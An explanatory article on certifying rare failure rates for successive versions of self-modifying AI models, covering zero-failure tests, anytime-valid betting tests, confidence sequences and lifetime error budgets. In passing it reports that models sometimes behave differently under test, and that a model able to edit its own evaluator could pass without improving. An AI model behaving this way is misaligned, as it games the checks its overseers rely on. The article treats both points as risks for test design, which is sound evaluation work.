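# Re-certifying rare failure rates across successive versions of a self-modifying model

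## What it means to certify a failure rate for one version of a model

Certifying a failure rate statistically means estimating an upper limit on how often a system fails. A tester runs the system many times under conditions that resemble its real use, counts the failures, and works out which failure rates are too high to fit that count. Nuclear engineers use this method for the software that shuts down reactors, and drug regulators use the same arithmetic for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. For AI models, it is mainly used for failures too rare to show up in an ordinary benchmark. An assistant that deletes the wrong files once in 100,000 tasks will almost certainly finish a benchmark of a few hundred tasks without doing so.

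The method requires a system that does not change. Some AI systems now rewrite their own instructions, code or even weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that are learned in training and determine a model's output), and each rewrite may change how often the system fails. The question is then whether a guarantee about rare failures can be maintained through a long series of such changes, and how much testing that would take.

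A *version* is a model together with its prompts, tools and settings, frozen at one moment. Changing any of these makes a new version. The version now in use is the *incumbent*, and a changed version that might replace it is the *candidate*. A *query* is one run of one version on one input, and it ends in a verdict of failure or no failure. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a version fails on a query drawn from a stated distribution of inputs, and the *threshold*, p₀, is the largest acceptable failure rate. A *certificate* is a statement that a version's failure rate is at most p₀, issued by a procedure with a known chance of error. The *error level*, δ, is the largest allowed probability that the procedure certifies a version whose failure rate exceeds p₀. The running example uses a threshold of one failure in 100,000 queries and an error level of 5%.

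The failure rate averages over variation in the inputs and in the model's responses to the same input. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports non-zero failure probabilities even when the prompt and all settings stayed fixed, so one safe response to a prompt does not show that the model will respond safely to it again. For the model used to calibrate the method, the estimated failure probability was near zero after a few repetitions and settled at a higher value only after more.

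A *self-modifying model* is one whose own output determines its next version. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let an open model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights through Python code, without any training. One of its edits raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems not used in any editing session. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, given the same tools, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the weights fixed and had a coding agent rewrite the program around them, producing one new agent in each of 80 iterations. Prompts are even easier to rewrite. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, says that agents that edit themselves usually keep a change if it raises the score on a small held-out set. The set in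 those experiments had 40 problems.

### The zero-failure test

The simplest certifying procedure passes a version only if it completes a set number of queries, n, without one failure. If the version fails at rate p, the chance of one clean query is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean queries in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance shrinks as p grows. So among the versions that ought to fail the test, those just above the threshold have the best chance of slipping through, and even they pass with probability below (1 − p₀)^n. The tester keeps to the error level by choosing n so that

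(1 − p₀)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p₀)). For small p₀ the denominator is almost exactly p₀, which leaves

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p₀.

For the running example, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, and dividing by 0.00001 gives about 300,000 queries (299,572 exactly). Because 2.996 is close to 3, the calculation has a shorthand called the *rule of three*, which says that at an error level of 5%, n clean trials support an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) start from the same equation but fix the number of clean trials and solve for the bound.

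| Threshold p₀ | Clean queries needed, δ = 5% | Clean queries needed, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The number of queries needed depends mainly on how rare the failure is. A threshold ten times stricter requires ten times as many queries, while an error level five times stricter requires only about 50% more.

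Current practice falls near the top of the table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews the public prompt sets that developers use to check whether a model produces harmful output. A model that does so once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. The largest suite in that review has 2,100 prompts, and a run with no harmful output supports an upper limit of one in 701, more than 140 times higher than the threshold in the running example. Zhang and colleagues used even smaller samples to grade the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine: 10 tasks at first, 60 for agents that still worked and 200 for the best on one benchmark. That may be enough to tell a 20% success rate from a 50% one, but even 200 runs without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 1.5%.

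The 5% error level means that the procedure certifies at most one in twenty of the versions that are worse than the threshold. It does not mean that a certified version has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested candidates are bad. If every candidate were bad, every certificate would be wrong, even though the error rate of the procedure was still within 5%.

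The test also often rejects versions whose failure rates are acceptable. A version that fails once in 200,000 queries, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299,572 queries without a failure. At one failure in a million the chance is 74%, and a version needs a rate of about one in 5.8 million to pass 95% of the time. A tester can plan from the start to tolerate one failure, which raises the requirement to about 474,000 queries. Deciding to tolerate a failure only after seeing it invalidates the guarantee, as does any other change of plan that depends on the results so far.

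### What the test assumes

The formula holds only if the version stays unchanged throughout the test, the queries represent real use, the trials are independent, and the judge (the person or system that decides whether an output is a failure) recognises failures. According to Bishop and Povyakalo's summary, IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of control systems, includes all of these conditions except the first. Reactor software does not modify itself, so there is little need to state that it must stay the same.

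To freeze a self-modifying model, the tester has to fix its weights, prompts and tool definitions, and any memory it carries from one query to the next. An agent that writes notes to itself during the test is a different version by the end.

Representative queries matter because a failure may be common in one kind of use and absent elsewhere. Bishop and Povyakalo divide the inputs into classes and multiply the bound by a scale factor when the mix in use differs from the mix in the test. This factor is the largest ratio, over all classes, of a class's share in use to its share in the test. Suppose that requests about medication make up 0.1% of a 300,000-query test, or 300 queries, but 1% of real traffic. All the failures could lie in that class, so the bound grows tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If somebody foresees the problem, adding 2,700 queries about medication, less than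 1% of the test, would restore the original bound. The problem is worse if the test omits a kind of use altogether, because no finite factor covers it.

Test results are not independent when failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect reasons for clustering from earlier work on software. Successive inputs may stay in a region where failures are more likely, or one failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that the steps of a language-model agent's work are not independent trials either, because each step depends on the context that earlier steps have built up.

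A clean record contains no evidence about clustering. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports three trials in which children received varnish, many of them repeatedly, and no treatment-related harm occurred. The researchers therefore could not estimate how strongly harms within one child would be correlated, so they calculated the bound for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The same can be done for a model if, for example, 300,000 clean queries consist of 30,000 conversations with ten turns each. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ the correlation within it. The bound stays at 1 in 100,000 if ρ = 0, but rises to 5.5 in 100,000 if ρ = 0.5 and to 10 in 100,000 if ρ = 1, because the test then amounts to only 30,000 trials. Salako and Zhao even find situations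 in which a clean record gives less confidence than a record with some failures, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

It is safest to treat the whole conversation or task as the query and to start each one from the same initial state. Nuclear engineers can do this with almost no extra work, since operators normally reset a protection system after it shuts down a reactor. Testing an agent that works for hours on a task this way requires running 300,000 complete tasks.

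### Judges that make mistakes

Nobody reads 300,000 outputs by hand, so the judge is usually another language model. Its mistakes are of two kinds, false alarms and missed failures, and they do quite different damage. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula that turns a threshold on real failures into a threshold on flagged outputs:

flagged threshold = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p₀.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound outputs that the judge flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags.

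Suppose the judge catches every failure but raises a false alarm on one sound output in 1,000. Over 300,000 queries, a version exactly at the threshold produces about 3 real failures and 300 false alarms, while a flawless version produces about 300 false alarms. Chance alone typically shifts such counts by about 17 in either direction, which hides the difference of 3. Subtracting the false alarms statistically would take about 27 million queries to give a flawless version an even chance of passing, and the tester would also have to know the false-alarm rate to well within 1% of its value. It is far easier to have someone reread the 300 or so flagged outputs and remove the false alarms, after which the zero-failure test works again.

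Missed failures can't be corrected this way, because they are among the 299,700 outputs that nobody rereads. If the judge catches a share s of failures, a clean test of n queries bounds only the rate of failures the judge would catch, and the bound on the real rate is 3/(n × s). With a judge that catches 80% of failures, 300,000 clean queries give a bound of 1.25 failures in 100,000. If the judge catches only half, the bound is 2 in 100,000, and the tester needs 600,000 clean queries to certify the original threshold of 1 in 100,000.

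That correction requires knowing s, which is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of outputs with reliable labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of expert labels with a much larger pool that only the judge has labelled. At one failure in 100,000, a random set of 1,000 labelled outputs contains on average 0.01 failures, too few to measure what share the judge catches. In practice the tester has to plant or provoke failures and hope that the judge does as well on kinds of failure nobody thought of. Medical reviewers face a similar problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

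If the version behaves differently under test, the certificate covers only the behaviour that the test elicited, and no judge can fix this. Federico Cassano, research lead for a coding model at the software company Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes do behave differently under test.

### How far testing alone can reach

Even if every assumption holds, some failure rates are too low for any feasible test to certify. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the classic statement of this limit. It addresses requirements such as the one for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation.

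Their Bayesian argument starts from a tester's belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. It assumes that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate λ per hour and that the tester, having no initial opinion, treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀), so high values are less plausible than low ones. Averaging over λ with these weights gives a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) that the program survives a further t hours. This is one half when t = t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a further billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years, or 114 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

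One could object that no engineer starts from ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure and has passed a 1,000-hour test. They look for prior beliefs that would justify the claim that it meets this requirement. In one such set of beliefs, the tester gave the program a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours without failure before the test. The test raises that to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior beliefs.

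They then ask whether other evidence could supply such confidence, and two of their answers bear on self-modifying models. The first is the track record of the process that builds the software. If a process has produced n acceptable products out of n, and the tester again starts from ignorance, the expected chance that the next is acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good versions in a row, the chance that the eleventh is bad is about 8%. The formula also assumes that the process stays the same. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built agents that can rewrite the procedure they use to produce their successors, and the assumption fails for those agents.

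The other answer concerns small, careful improvements. In mechanical engineering, a long series of them can build trust in a design. Littlewood and Strigini argue that in software a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do. They cite evidence that some large programs had been fixed so many times that the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the changed program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

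A limit of one failure in 100,000 queries is much less strict than the aircraft requirement, but ten times stricter than one in 10,000, which by their account was the lowest failure rate that anyone could assume for safety-critical software under British nuclear guidance. At one query per second, running 300,000 queries takes about three and a half days, and less if they run in parallel. A threshold of one in a billion would take about 95 years at the same pace. A single frozen version can therefore feasibly be certified at one in 100,000, provided that the judge is good and the queries resemble those in actual use.

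The 300,000 clean queries count only for the version that was tested on them, and the zero-failure test has no way to credit them to the next version. Bishop and Povyakalo note that when a nuclear protection system fails a test, its engineers correct the software and retest it from scratch, which is tolerable for a product that seldom changes. AI models can change much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it for significant regressions on a set of evaluations. Cursor makes those changes itself, but a model that edits itself could change just as often, and the amount of testing would grow quickly if every version had to start again.

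## Testing one version while watching the results come in

The zero-failure test fixes the number of queries beforehand and gives one verdict at the end. In practice, testers see failures as they happen, and they would like to drop a bad candidate early or run a few more queries on one that has failed once but otherwise looks sound. Ordinary statistical tests do not allow this, but *anytime-valid* tests keep their error guarantee however often the tester inspects the results and whenever testing stops.

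### Why repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose a tester plans for 299,572 queries and sees one failure. They extend the test to about 474,000 queries, the number for a test that allows one failure. After a second failure they extend it to 630,000, and after a third to 775,000. Each of these tests has a 5% error on its own, but running them one after another gives a bad version several chances to pass. A version exactly at the threshold passes at the first stage 5% of the time. In another 2.6% of cases, it passes at the second stage because it fails once during the first stage and not again before the second ends. The third and fourth stages add 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points, for a total of 10.8%. If the tester never gives up, the version is certain to pass, because chance eventually produces a stretch with few enough failures.

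Checking the results more often leads to more wrong certifications. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated tests with a threshold of 2% and an error level of 5%. They were certifying how often an update changes a model's decisions outside the area it was meant to affect, but the statistics are the same for failures. A tester who computed a standard fixed-sample bound once, after 20,000 queries, wrongly certified 4.4% of the versions that were exactly at the threshold. A tester who recomputed the bound after every five queries, and stopped as soon as it allowed a certificate, wrongly certified 33%.

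Statisticians have long warned against checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the warnings back to 1940, when William Feller noticed the practice in research on extrasensory perception. They also mention an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-modifying agent inspects its own statistics in every round, which makes fixed-sample inference invalid from the start.

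One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned looks. This is valid but stricter than necessary because, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) explains, it ignores the dependence between the looks. The results after 1,005 queries are almost the same data as the results after 1,000, so the second look adds far less risk than a separate test would.

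### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Abraham Wald found a better remedy in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. The tester chooses a rate q below the threshold and, after each query, asks how much more probable the result is if the version fails at rate q than if it fails at rate p₀. The answer is one of two numbers:

after a query without a failure: (1 − q) / (1 − p₀)

after a failure: q / p₀

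Each query without a failure contributes a number slightly above 1, and each failure contributes a number below 1. The tester multiplies these numbers together as the results come in and certifies the version when the product reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error level. At an error level of 5%, this threshold is 20.

Ramdas and colleagues explain tests of this kind as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the version's failure rate is p₀ or higher. Each query multiplies the bettor's wealth by one of the two numbers above. If the failure rate is exactly p₀, the average multiplier is

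p₀ × q/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) = q + (1 − q) = 1,

so the game is fair. If the failure rate is higher, the bettor loses money on average, because the losing result comes up more often. No version that ought to fail the test therefore lets the bettor expect a profit, and if the wealth grows large anyway, that is evidence that the version is better than the threshold.

The bettor's wealth is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound follows from *Ville's inequality*, which *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) dates to 1939. The inequality applies to any wealth that starts at 1, never falls below zero and never grows on average.

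To prove this, suppose the bettor stops playing when the wealth reaches 1/δ or after N queries, whichever comes first. Stopping cannot turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the average final wealth is still at most 1. Let P be the chance that the wealth reaches 1/δ within N queries. If it does, the bettor leaves with at least 1/δ, and otherwise with at least zero, so the average is at least P/δ. Since the average is at most 1, P is at most δ. This holds for every N, so it also holds for a game that never ends.

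The proof does not depend on why the tester stops. The tester may check the results after every query and stop out of impatience or because the money has run out. They may also resume the test months later from the wealth it had reached, provided that the version has stayed frozen. They may change q during the test based on the results so far, as long as they fix each bet before running its query. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule to evaluate language models, rejecting a hypothesis once the wealth against it reaches 1/δ, and also requires that the model be fixed before the test inputs are drawn.

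Podkopaev and Ramdas note that Wald's test works only when the distributions of the data under both hypotheses are known. That rules it out for many measures of model performance, but not for failure counts. Each query either fails or doesn't, so the failure rate fully determines the distribution.

### Choosing the bet for rare failures

The guarantee holds for any q below the threshold. The choice of q determines how long a good version takes to be certified and how far each failure sets it back.

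With q = 0, the bettor stakes everything on the version never failing. Each query without a failure multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − p₀), and in the running example the wealth reaches 20 after 299,572 such queries. This is the same as the zero-failure test, so being able to stop at any time requires no extra queries here. But a single failure reduces the wealth to zero permanently, so the test rejects about 26% of versions whose failure rate is only one in a million queries.

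With q = p₀/10, the bettor allows for an occasional failure. The logarithm of the wealth now rises by about p₀ − q, or 0.000009, with each query that does not fail. It has to reach ln(20), or 2.996, which takes about 333,000 queries if none fail. Each failure divides the wealth by ten, and recovering from that takes another ln(10)/0.000009, or about 256,000, queries. A version therefore needs about 589,000 queries to be certified if it fails once, or 845,000 if it fails twice.

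Testing this way works much better for the version that fails once in a million queries. It has a 72% chance of being certified at 333,000 queries, 90% by 589,000 and 96% by 845,000. It is certain to pass if the test continues for long enough, and it needs about 447,000 queries on average. The drawback is that versions that do not fail at all need 11% more queries.

The same bet works less well for versions closer to the threshold. Each failure cancels the progress from 256,000 queries without one, so a version that fails more often than once in 256,000 queries moves further from certification on average, even if its rate is acceptable. A version that fails once in 200,000 queries, half the permitted rate, has about a 51% chance of ever being certified, which is still higher than its 22% chance in the zero-failure test.

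Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the tester abandons the version. If that limit is a wealth of 0.05, a version that fails at rate q has at most a 5% chance of being abandoned, again by Ville's inequality but with the two hypotheses swapped. With q = p₀/10, two failures in the first 179,000 queries are enough to end the test. A candidate that fails once in 1,000 queries would usually be abandoned after a few thousand, leaving the rest of the budget for other candidates. Abandoning a version early cannot produce a wrong certificate, so the error level still holds.

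A tester who doesn't know roughly what the version's true rate is can divide the stake among several bets and add up the winnings. A sum of fair games is also a fair game, so Ville's inequality still applies. Usama and Qadir put half the stake on a rate of zero and divide the other half equally among nine rates, from one-tenth of the threshold to nine-tenths. In the running example, certification with this split takes about 346,000 queries if none fails and about 773,000 if one does. The tester could also use results from earlier versions to choose the bets, because a bad bet delays a certificate but cannot make it invalid.

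### Confidence sequences

These tests check only whether the failure rate is below a threshold chosen in advance. Testers often prefer to have a running upper limit on the rate and decide later which threshold it meets. A *confidence sequence* provides this limit through a series of confidence bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives a weaker guarantee than a confidence sequence. If the tester computes an interval after every query, each has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, but the chance that all of them contain it is much lower. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) attributes the difference to where the words "for all t" appear. In a confidence sequence they are inside the probability statement, so the 95% applies to the whole series. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed confidence sequences in the 1960s.

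Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from many betting games played in parallel. For each possible value m of the failure rate, there is a game in which the bettor bets against the claim that the true rate is m. When the bettor's wealth in a game reaches 20, the tester rules out that value of m. The values not yet ruled out form the confidence set. By Ville's inequality, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in the game for the true rate, so the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever ruling that rate out.

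If the bettor plays every game with q = 0, this construction yields the rule of three. After t queries without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/t, and the tester can read it off at any moment. The first failure ends all the games but doesn't undo the conclusions already reached. If a version runs 200,000 queries without a failure and then fails, it misses the certificate for one in 100,000, but the limit of 1.5 in 100,000 that it had already reached still holds. That limit can't improve after the failure, however well the version does.

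The bettor has to spread the stake over many rates to keep the limit improving after a failure. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) explains that a sequence built on a single alternative never shrinks to zero width, and that using a mixture of alternatives solves this. Anytime validity then widens the interval only moderately in ordinary problems. One of the paper's sequences stays less than twice as wide as the standard fixed-sample interval while the sample grows by five orders of magnitude.

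For rare failures, a careless mixture costs much more. A natural choice is to spread the stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, which statisticians call a Beta mixture with a uniform prior. After t queries with S failures, the wealth in the game against rate p is

B(1 + S, 1 + t − S) / (p^S × (1 − p)^(t − S)),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that adds up the winnings from all the bets. If there are no failures, B(1, 1 + t) is simply 1/(t + 1), and the wealth against the threshold p₀ reaches 1/δ when

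(t + 1) × (1 − p₀)^t ≤ δ.

This is the condition for the zero-failure test with an extra factor of t + 1. Because of that factor, the running example needs about 1.74 million queries without a failure, nearly six times as many as the zero-failure test requires.

This happens because only one part in 100,000 of the stake is on rates below the threshold, and the rest is on rates too high to certify. That small part has to grow until it alone is worth 20 units. The penalty is smaller when failures are common. At a threshold of 2%, Usama and Qadir report 451 queries for the uniform mixture, about three times the minimum of 149, and 172 for the mixture restricted to rates below the threshold. The uniform mixture also leaves most of the permitted 5% error unused. In their simulation, it wrongly certified only 0.05% of versions exactly at the threshold, compared with 3.3% for the restricted mixture.

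For the threshold of one in 100,000, the bets compare as follows.

| Where the stake goes | Queries needed with no failure | Queries needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| All on a rate of zero | 300,000 | no certificate |
| All on one-tenth of the threshold | 333,000 | 589,000 |
| All on half the threshold | 599,000 | 738,000 |
| Half on zero, half spread over nine rates below the threshold | 346,000 | 773,000 |
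| Evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 | 1,740,000 | 2,060,000 |

All five are anytime-valid and differ in their choice of bet. The uniform mixture has a drawback, but it gives limits for every threshold at once, which is useful to a tester who has not yet decided how strict to be. A tester who knows the threshold beforehand gains little from it.

Some confidence sequences are hopeless for failures this rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers from a language model until it can tell whether the rate of unacceptable answers is above or below a limit. It uses a sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, and after n samples the margin of error is

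√( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n ).

For a limit of 10%, this margin is small enough after about 300 samples without a bad answer, compared with 29 for the zero-failure test. For a limit of one in 100,000, it takes about 36 billion samples. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much chance variation when failures are rare as when they are as common as heads in coin tosses. The count varies far less than that when the failure rate is tiny, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas designed their betting games to take advantage of this low variance. Both methods are valid at any stopping time, so knowing that a test is "anytime-valid" isn't enough to tell whether it needs too many samples to be practical.

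### The fewest queries that could suffice

A cleverer bet might seem able to bring the number well below 300,000. Usama and Qadir prove a limit that applies to every sequential procedure, whether or not it involves betting. It uses a measure of how easy it is to tell two failure rates apart, the *relative entropy*:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This is zero if a and b are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose that a procedure wrongly certifies bad versions with probability at most δ, and certifies a good version, whose true failure rate is r, with probability at least 1 − β. Then the average number of queries it spends on that good version is at least

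kl(1 − β‖δ) / kl(r‖p₀).

The proof applies the same testing procedure to two versions, a good one with rate r and a bad one with a rate just above p₀. If evidence is measured by the logarithm of Wald's ratio, each query on the good version provides an average of kl(r‖p₀) in evidence that it isn't the bad one. The average total when testing stops is therefore kl(r‖p₀) multiplied by the average number of queries. The verdict is a summary of the test record, so it can't distinguish the two versions better than the full record can. "Certified" has a probability of at least 1 − β for the good version and at most δ for the bad one, so the verdict alone provides average evidence of at least kl(1 − β‖δ). The record must provide at least as much, and dividing by the evidence per query gives the bound on the average number of queries. Statisticians call this a *change-of-measure* argument because it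 evaluates the same procedure under two different probabilities.

One gap remains in this sketch, because a valid procedure may run forever on a bad version and leave no final verdict to compare. Usama and Qadir close the gap by stopping the test after a fixed number of queries and then letting that number grow.

If the procedure is to certify the good version with near certainty, the bound becomes ln(1/δ)/kl(r‖p₀). For the running example, that gives these minimum averages:

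| True failure rate | Fewest queries on average |
|---|---|
| Zero | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 447,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 627,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1,950,000 |
| 9 in 1,000,000 | 58,000,000 |

The zero-failure test needs 300,000 queries for a flawless version, and a bet on one failure in a million needs 447,000 on average if that is the true rate. Both tests are as fast as any test can be for the version they bet on, because the likelihood ratio for the true alternative is the bet that makes wealth grow fastest, as Ramdas and colleagues show. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves a related limit on speed for tests that are certain to stop eventually when the alternative is true. As the error level approaches zero, this limit holds in practically every individual run as well as on average.

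The zero-failure test rejects about a quarter of the versions that fail once in a million queries, but it uses close to the fewest queries possible for a test with that rejection rate. If the tester stops at the first failure, testing such a version takes about 259,000 queries on average. Any procedure that certifies those versions 74% of the time needs an average of at least 248,000. Certifying them more often requires more queries, whichever bet the tester chooses.

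The bottom row of the table shows that the number of runs needed rises steeply near the threshold. Telling a rate of 9 in a million from one of 10 in a million amounts to measuring the rate precisely. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that measuring a failure probability of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about ten million runs. Certification takes far fewer runs than measurement only when the version's failure rate is well below the threshold. A developer who wants to certify versions with a reasonable number of runs should therefore aim for models with failure rates at most a tenth of the threshold.

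The time testing takes can already determine whether anyone uses such a procedure. Sengupta designed an anytime-valid check for edits to an agent's prompts and tools, but left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long.

As with the zero-failure test, cutting the error level from 5% to 0.1% multiplies every figure in the table by only 2.3. This small increase helps when certifying many versions, since each new certificate is another chance to be wrong.

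## Error budgets that cover every version

A 5% error level covers a single test. Suppose a model produces 100 successive versions that all fail slightly more often than the threshold allows, and a tester tests each one separately at the 5% level. The chance of rejecting all 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the tester has a 99.4% chance of issuing at least one false certificate and will issue five on average.

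Each of these tests still kept its *per-test guarantee*, which limits the chance that any particular bad version passes. A *lifetime guarantee* is stronger and limits the *lifetime error*, the probability that the series contains even one false certificate. A *share guarantee* is weaker than a lifetime guarantee and limits the expected fraction of issued certificates that are false. Statisticians call the lifetime error the familywise error rate, and they call this expected fraction the false discovery rate.

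The choice depends on how much harm one bad version can do. If it could delete a company's data, the tester needs a lifetime guarantee. If the damage is limited and a better version will soon replace the bad one, a small share of false certificates may be tolerable.

### Spending the error budget

For a lifetime guarantee, the tester sets an *error budget*, the total lifetime error they will accept, and divides it among the tests. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So if test number k has error level δₖ and all the levels add up to at most δ, the lifetime error is at most δ.

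With 100 planned tests and a budget of 5%, equal shares give each test a level of 0.05%. A zero-failure test then needs ln(2,000)/p₀, or about 760,000 clean queries, two and a half times the number for a single test at 5%. But equal shares work only if the tester knows the number of tests beforehand, and a model that keeps changing itself has no planned last version. The tester needs an endless series of levels with a finite sum. A common choice is

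δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²),

which adds up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Another is δ/(k(k + 1)). Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is again δ. For the threshold of one failure in 100,000 and a lifetime error of 5%, the zero-failure test needs these numbers of clean queries:

| Test number | Equal shares of 100 tests | 6δ/(π²k²) | δ/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
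| 1 | 760,000 | 349,000 | 369,000 |
| 10 | 760,000 | 810,000 | 770,000 |
| 100 | 760,000 | 1,270,000 | 1,222,000 |
| 1,000 | budget used up | 1,731,000 | 1,681,000 |

Under the first schedule, the hundredth test has an error level of 3 in a million. This is over 16,000 times stricter than 5%, but the test takes only about four times as many queries as a test at 5%, because the number of queries depends on the logarithm of the error level. Each doubling of the test number therefore adds about 139,000 queries.

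Longer tests also reject more good versions. A version that fails once in a million queries has a 28% chance of completing 1.27 million queries without a failure, compared with 74% for 300,000. A tester can avoid this problem by betting on a rate of one in a million, as described in the previous section. At the hundredth test, the tester has to multiply the stake by about 329,000 instead of 20, which takes 1.9 million queries on average for a version that fails at that rate.

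A tester who never lengthens the tests will eventually stop certifying anything. Under the first schedule, with a limit of one million queries per version, even a flawless record is strong enough only up to the 25th test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this result. If the levels have a finite sum and the strength of the evidence from one attempt has a fixed limit, the number of accepted changes is certain to be finite. The paper also points out that improvement can continue under a lifetime guarantee, because a tester can collect more evidence in later tests.

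### Candidates that depend on earlier results

The 40th version may exist only because the 39th failed its test in a certain way. The error level therefore has to hold for a candidate that somebody chose in the light of everything that happened before. Written out, the condition is that whenever candidate k is bad,

P(candidate k passes | everything known before its test) ≤ δₖ.

Averaged over all possible histories, the probability that candidate k is bad and passes is then at most δₖ, so the union bound gives a lifetime error of at most δ. The tests do not have to be independent, and the bound holds whether an engineer, the model itself or an adversary proposed the candidate.

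The simplest way to meet the condition is to freeze the candidate and only then draw new test prompts at random. The model may have had full access to every earlier test, but it cannot have adapted to prompts that nobody had drawn yet. The condition fails if a developer runs ten candidates on the same prompts and reports the best result as that candidate's test, so each of the ten needs its own share of the error budget.

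Failed attempts also use up the budget. Suppose a tester moves to the next level only after issuing a certificate, and the model keeps proposing bad versions. Each version is then tested at the first level, 3.04%, and by the hundredth attempt the chance that at least one has passed is 95%. Wu and colleagues therefore require the tester to record how much of the budget each attempt uses before seeing any results, and to count attempts that fail or are left unfinished. Restarting the system must not reset the count to one.

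They also place the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much error budget has been used outside the part of the system that the model may change, because a model that could edit its evaluator could pass without improving. If the developers want to change the evaluator or the threshold, the old certificates do not carry over, and the developers need to give a new argument that the tests remain valid.

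When a test ends in a certificate, by contrast, the tester can reuse its share of the error budget. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea, called *alpha-recycling*, to approving changes to medical prediction models. In its simplest form, the tester stays at the same error level after each success and moves to the next level only after a rejection. If the tester rejects the first bad version at a given level, the series moves on and no later version can cause an error at that level. So there is only one chance of error per level, however many good versions passed before, and the lifetime error is still at most the sum of the levels.

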